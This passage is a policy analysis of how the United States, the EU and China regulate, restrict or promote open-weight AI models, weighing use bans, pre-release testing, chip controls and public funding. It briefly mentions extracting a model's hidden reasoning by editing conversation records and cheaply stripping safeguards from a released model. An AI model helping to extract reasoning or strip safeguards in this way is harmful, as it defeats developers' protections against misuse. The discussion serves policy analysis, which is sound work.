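Uren reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Americans need a licence to export to companies on the Entity List. By mid-October the government had added no Chinese model developer to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In a joint report on 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China were still asking for penalties.

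The joint report also mentions that Z.ai is already on the Entity List. Z.ai was on the list when it published GLM-5.3, so a listing doesn't stop a company from releasing a strong model. The listing restricts what Americans can sell to Z.ai, but they can still download its weights.

Technical defences may have achieved more. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic stopped customers in October from editing the record of a conversation, which had been a way to extract a model's reasoning. It also began looking for accounts that copy in bulk. Anthropic says these and other measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. A source told The Business Times that such safeguards caused part of GLM-5.5's delay. Developers can still turn to a less protected model, so Anthropic wants other American companies to adopt similar defences.

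### Release

The United States, the EU and China all let developers publish the weights of capable models. The EU's AI Act waives some duties for developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold. They don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

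To qualify, a developer has to let anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate agreement for some commercial uses, so the hosting clauses of Kimi K3, Large 4 and Muse Spark Open probably disqualify them.

Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties. They have to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last two make little sense for public weights, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's machines and nobody needs to steal the weights. The duties that apply before release matter more, because a developer that finds a serious risk and can't reduce it may have to keep the weights private.

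People who modify a model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model counts as its developer only if they use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model at the threshold. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. At Trillium's list price and 40% of its peak speed, $3,000 buys about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/2,000 of the guidelines' limit.

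American policy on release has changed several times. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it came two years before GLM-5.3.

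In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the controls excluded published weights, so a developer could avoid them by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the controls, and it formally repealed them in the November 2026 chip rule. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and let developers decide whether to release them.

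Export controls on open weights would be hard to enforce. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For example, the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 applied to a model hosted on the company's own service.

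In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it exempts open models. American companies can voluntarily submit closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials may review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, so outsiders can't check exactly which models it covers.

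Exempting openly released models seems backwards, because nobody can recall them. The exemption probably made little difference in 2026, because the strongest American models were closed. A bigger weakness is that the framework doesn't cover foreign developers, so it wouldn't have delayed GLM-5.3.

Chinese AI law focuses on services offered to the public in China. Companies that run these services have had to control illegal content since August 2023, and influential services need a security assessment. The rules don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they barely apply to uploading weights to a foreign site. Standards guidance is broader but voluntary. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee helped publish in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to models built on it.

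China may introduce binding rules. Its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that broad could cover the release of model weights.

Beijing has also considered restricting exports of its best models. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will long tolerate the publication of powerful hacking tools with removable safeguards. But Beijing also has reasons to keep models open. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories, whose data can then improve the models. Beijing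 could try to keep the weights inside China, but one person with a copy could upload it abroad.

### Hosting

Companies that host models can already choose to filter requests and check their customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay attention to the companies that provide access to models. A government could make filtering and customer checks compulsory, which would hinder criminals who can't run a large model themselves, unless they rented chips directly, used a host in another country or settled for a smaller model.

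Lawfare mentions another idea from the July debate, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule would mainly affect legitimate customers. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Airbnb ran a small number of Chinese models, and only through approved American providers. If those providers dropped the models, some customers might turn to the developers' own services in China, which would be worse for privacy.

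### Use

A government can most easily limit what its own staff use. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

CTB and Zhou Zhou describe two broader proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies and "derivative" models based substantially on theirs. The House chairmen would extend restrictions to federal contractors and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the report's other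 ideas, including an AI bill of materials, or list of the models inside a product.

A supplier could evade these rules by renaming a model, and even an honest supplier may not know whether it complies. The Senate's definition covers distillation, so lawyers would have to decide whether Inkling, which used data from Kimi K2.5 early in its training, is "substantially" derived from Kimi. They would face a similar question about Composer 2, made by Cursor, which SpaceX, a large government contractor, has agreed to buy.

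In July, officials reportedly considered a general ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, but no such ban had appeared by early December. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, nonetheless urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### Four proposals

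Supporters of the main proposals are often trying to solve different problems, which explains some of the confusion in the debate.

| Proposal | Effect on criminals who download models | Effect on a hostile state's secret models | Effect on dependence on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by domestic firms | Almost none | None | Large, at a high cost to users |
| Testing of all sufficiently capable models | Could keep dangerous weights private, if foreign developers take part | Little, since a state can hide them | Little |
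| Chip controls and action against distillation | Delays some future models | Large, if the controls hold | Some, if Chinese models fall behind |
| Public funding for open models | None, or gives them better models | None | Large, if the models are good enough |

The argument for a ban is that companies could become dependent on Chinese models. The House chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies will always choose a lower upfront cost over security. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can often switch models by changing a setting. The chairmen reply that copies end up in other products under new names, which makes them harder to find than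 phone network equipment.

A ban is very weak protection against crime. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The chairmen themselves report that a hacker broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule for American companies wouldn't have affected that hacker. Uren opposes a ban because Chinese models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in security work.

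Amodei wants compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks, with the same rule for open and closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also supports covering open models, but calls banning them a terrible idea. With testing, a government wouldn't have to decide in advance whether openness is dangerous. It could allow the release of safe models and keep dangerous ones private before anyone else had copies.

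Critics suspect that testing would protect the largest companies. David Sacks, for example, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. If the tests cost $10 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million model and 20% to that of a $50 million one. Amodei favours exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. But this wouldn't help a small company with a very capable model, the competitor a large company would most like to slow down. Closed developers could also rely on filters to pass, while open developers would have to show that their models were safe without them. This difference reflects a real risk, but it would give closed developers an advantage. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests.

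Testing also needs foreign cooperation, since a single developer that refuses to test can publish weights for the whole world. Amodei accepts this, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

Amodei's other two measures are tighter chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. These and compulsory testing make up Anthropic's policy. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation lets it get around part of its chip shortage. Chip controls are the only one of the four proposals that would do much about a secret military model. They don't affect weights already public, and they slow the development of harmless Chinese models as well as dangerous ones. Truth on the Market proposes abandoning export controls that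 fail to achieve their aims, because of their unintended harms.

Anthropic and its critics are closer on distillation than the July dispute suggested. Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Both they and Amodei favor targeted legal and commercial measures. The difficult cases fall between ordinary use and unlawful extraction, such as a company that pays for an ordinary account and trains on the answers against the seller's terms.

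The letter also asks governments to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and to pay for shared datasets, tools and tests. The House chairmen want an American open-weight initiative. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The main reason for such support, according to Just Security, is that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models, and will choose Chinese ones if American ones disappear. The White House seems less committed, as its August list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

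Public money could easily go to releases that would happen anyway, since Amazon, Meta and Nvidia already publish weights for their own reasons. It would probably achieve more if spent on models with public data and code, which these companies have less reason to provide. Funding a frontier model would be riskier, because an American equivalent of GLM-5.3 could build the same exploits. A government that funds a model can at least make safety tests a condition of the grant, without waiting for a law that covers other developers.
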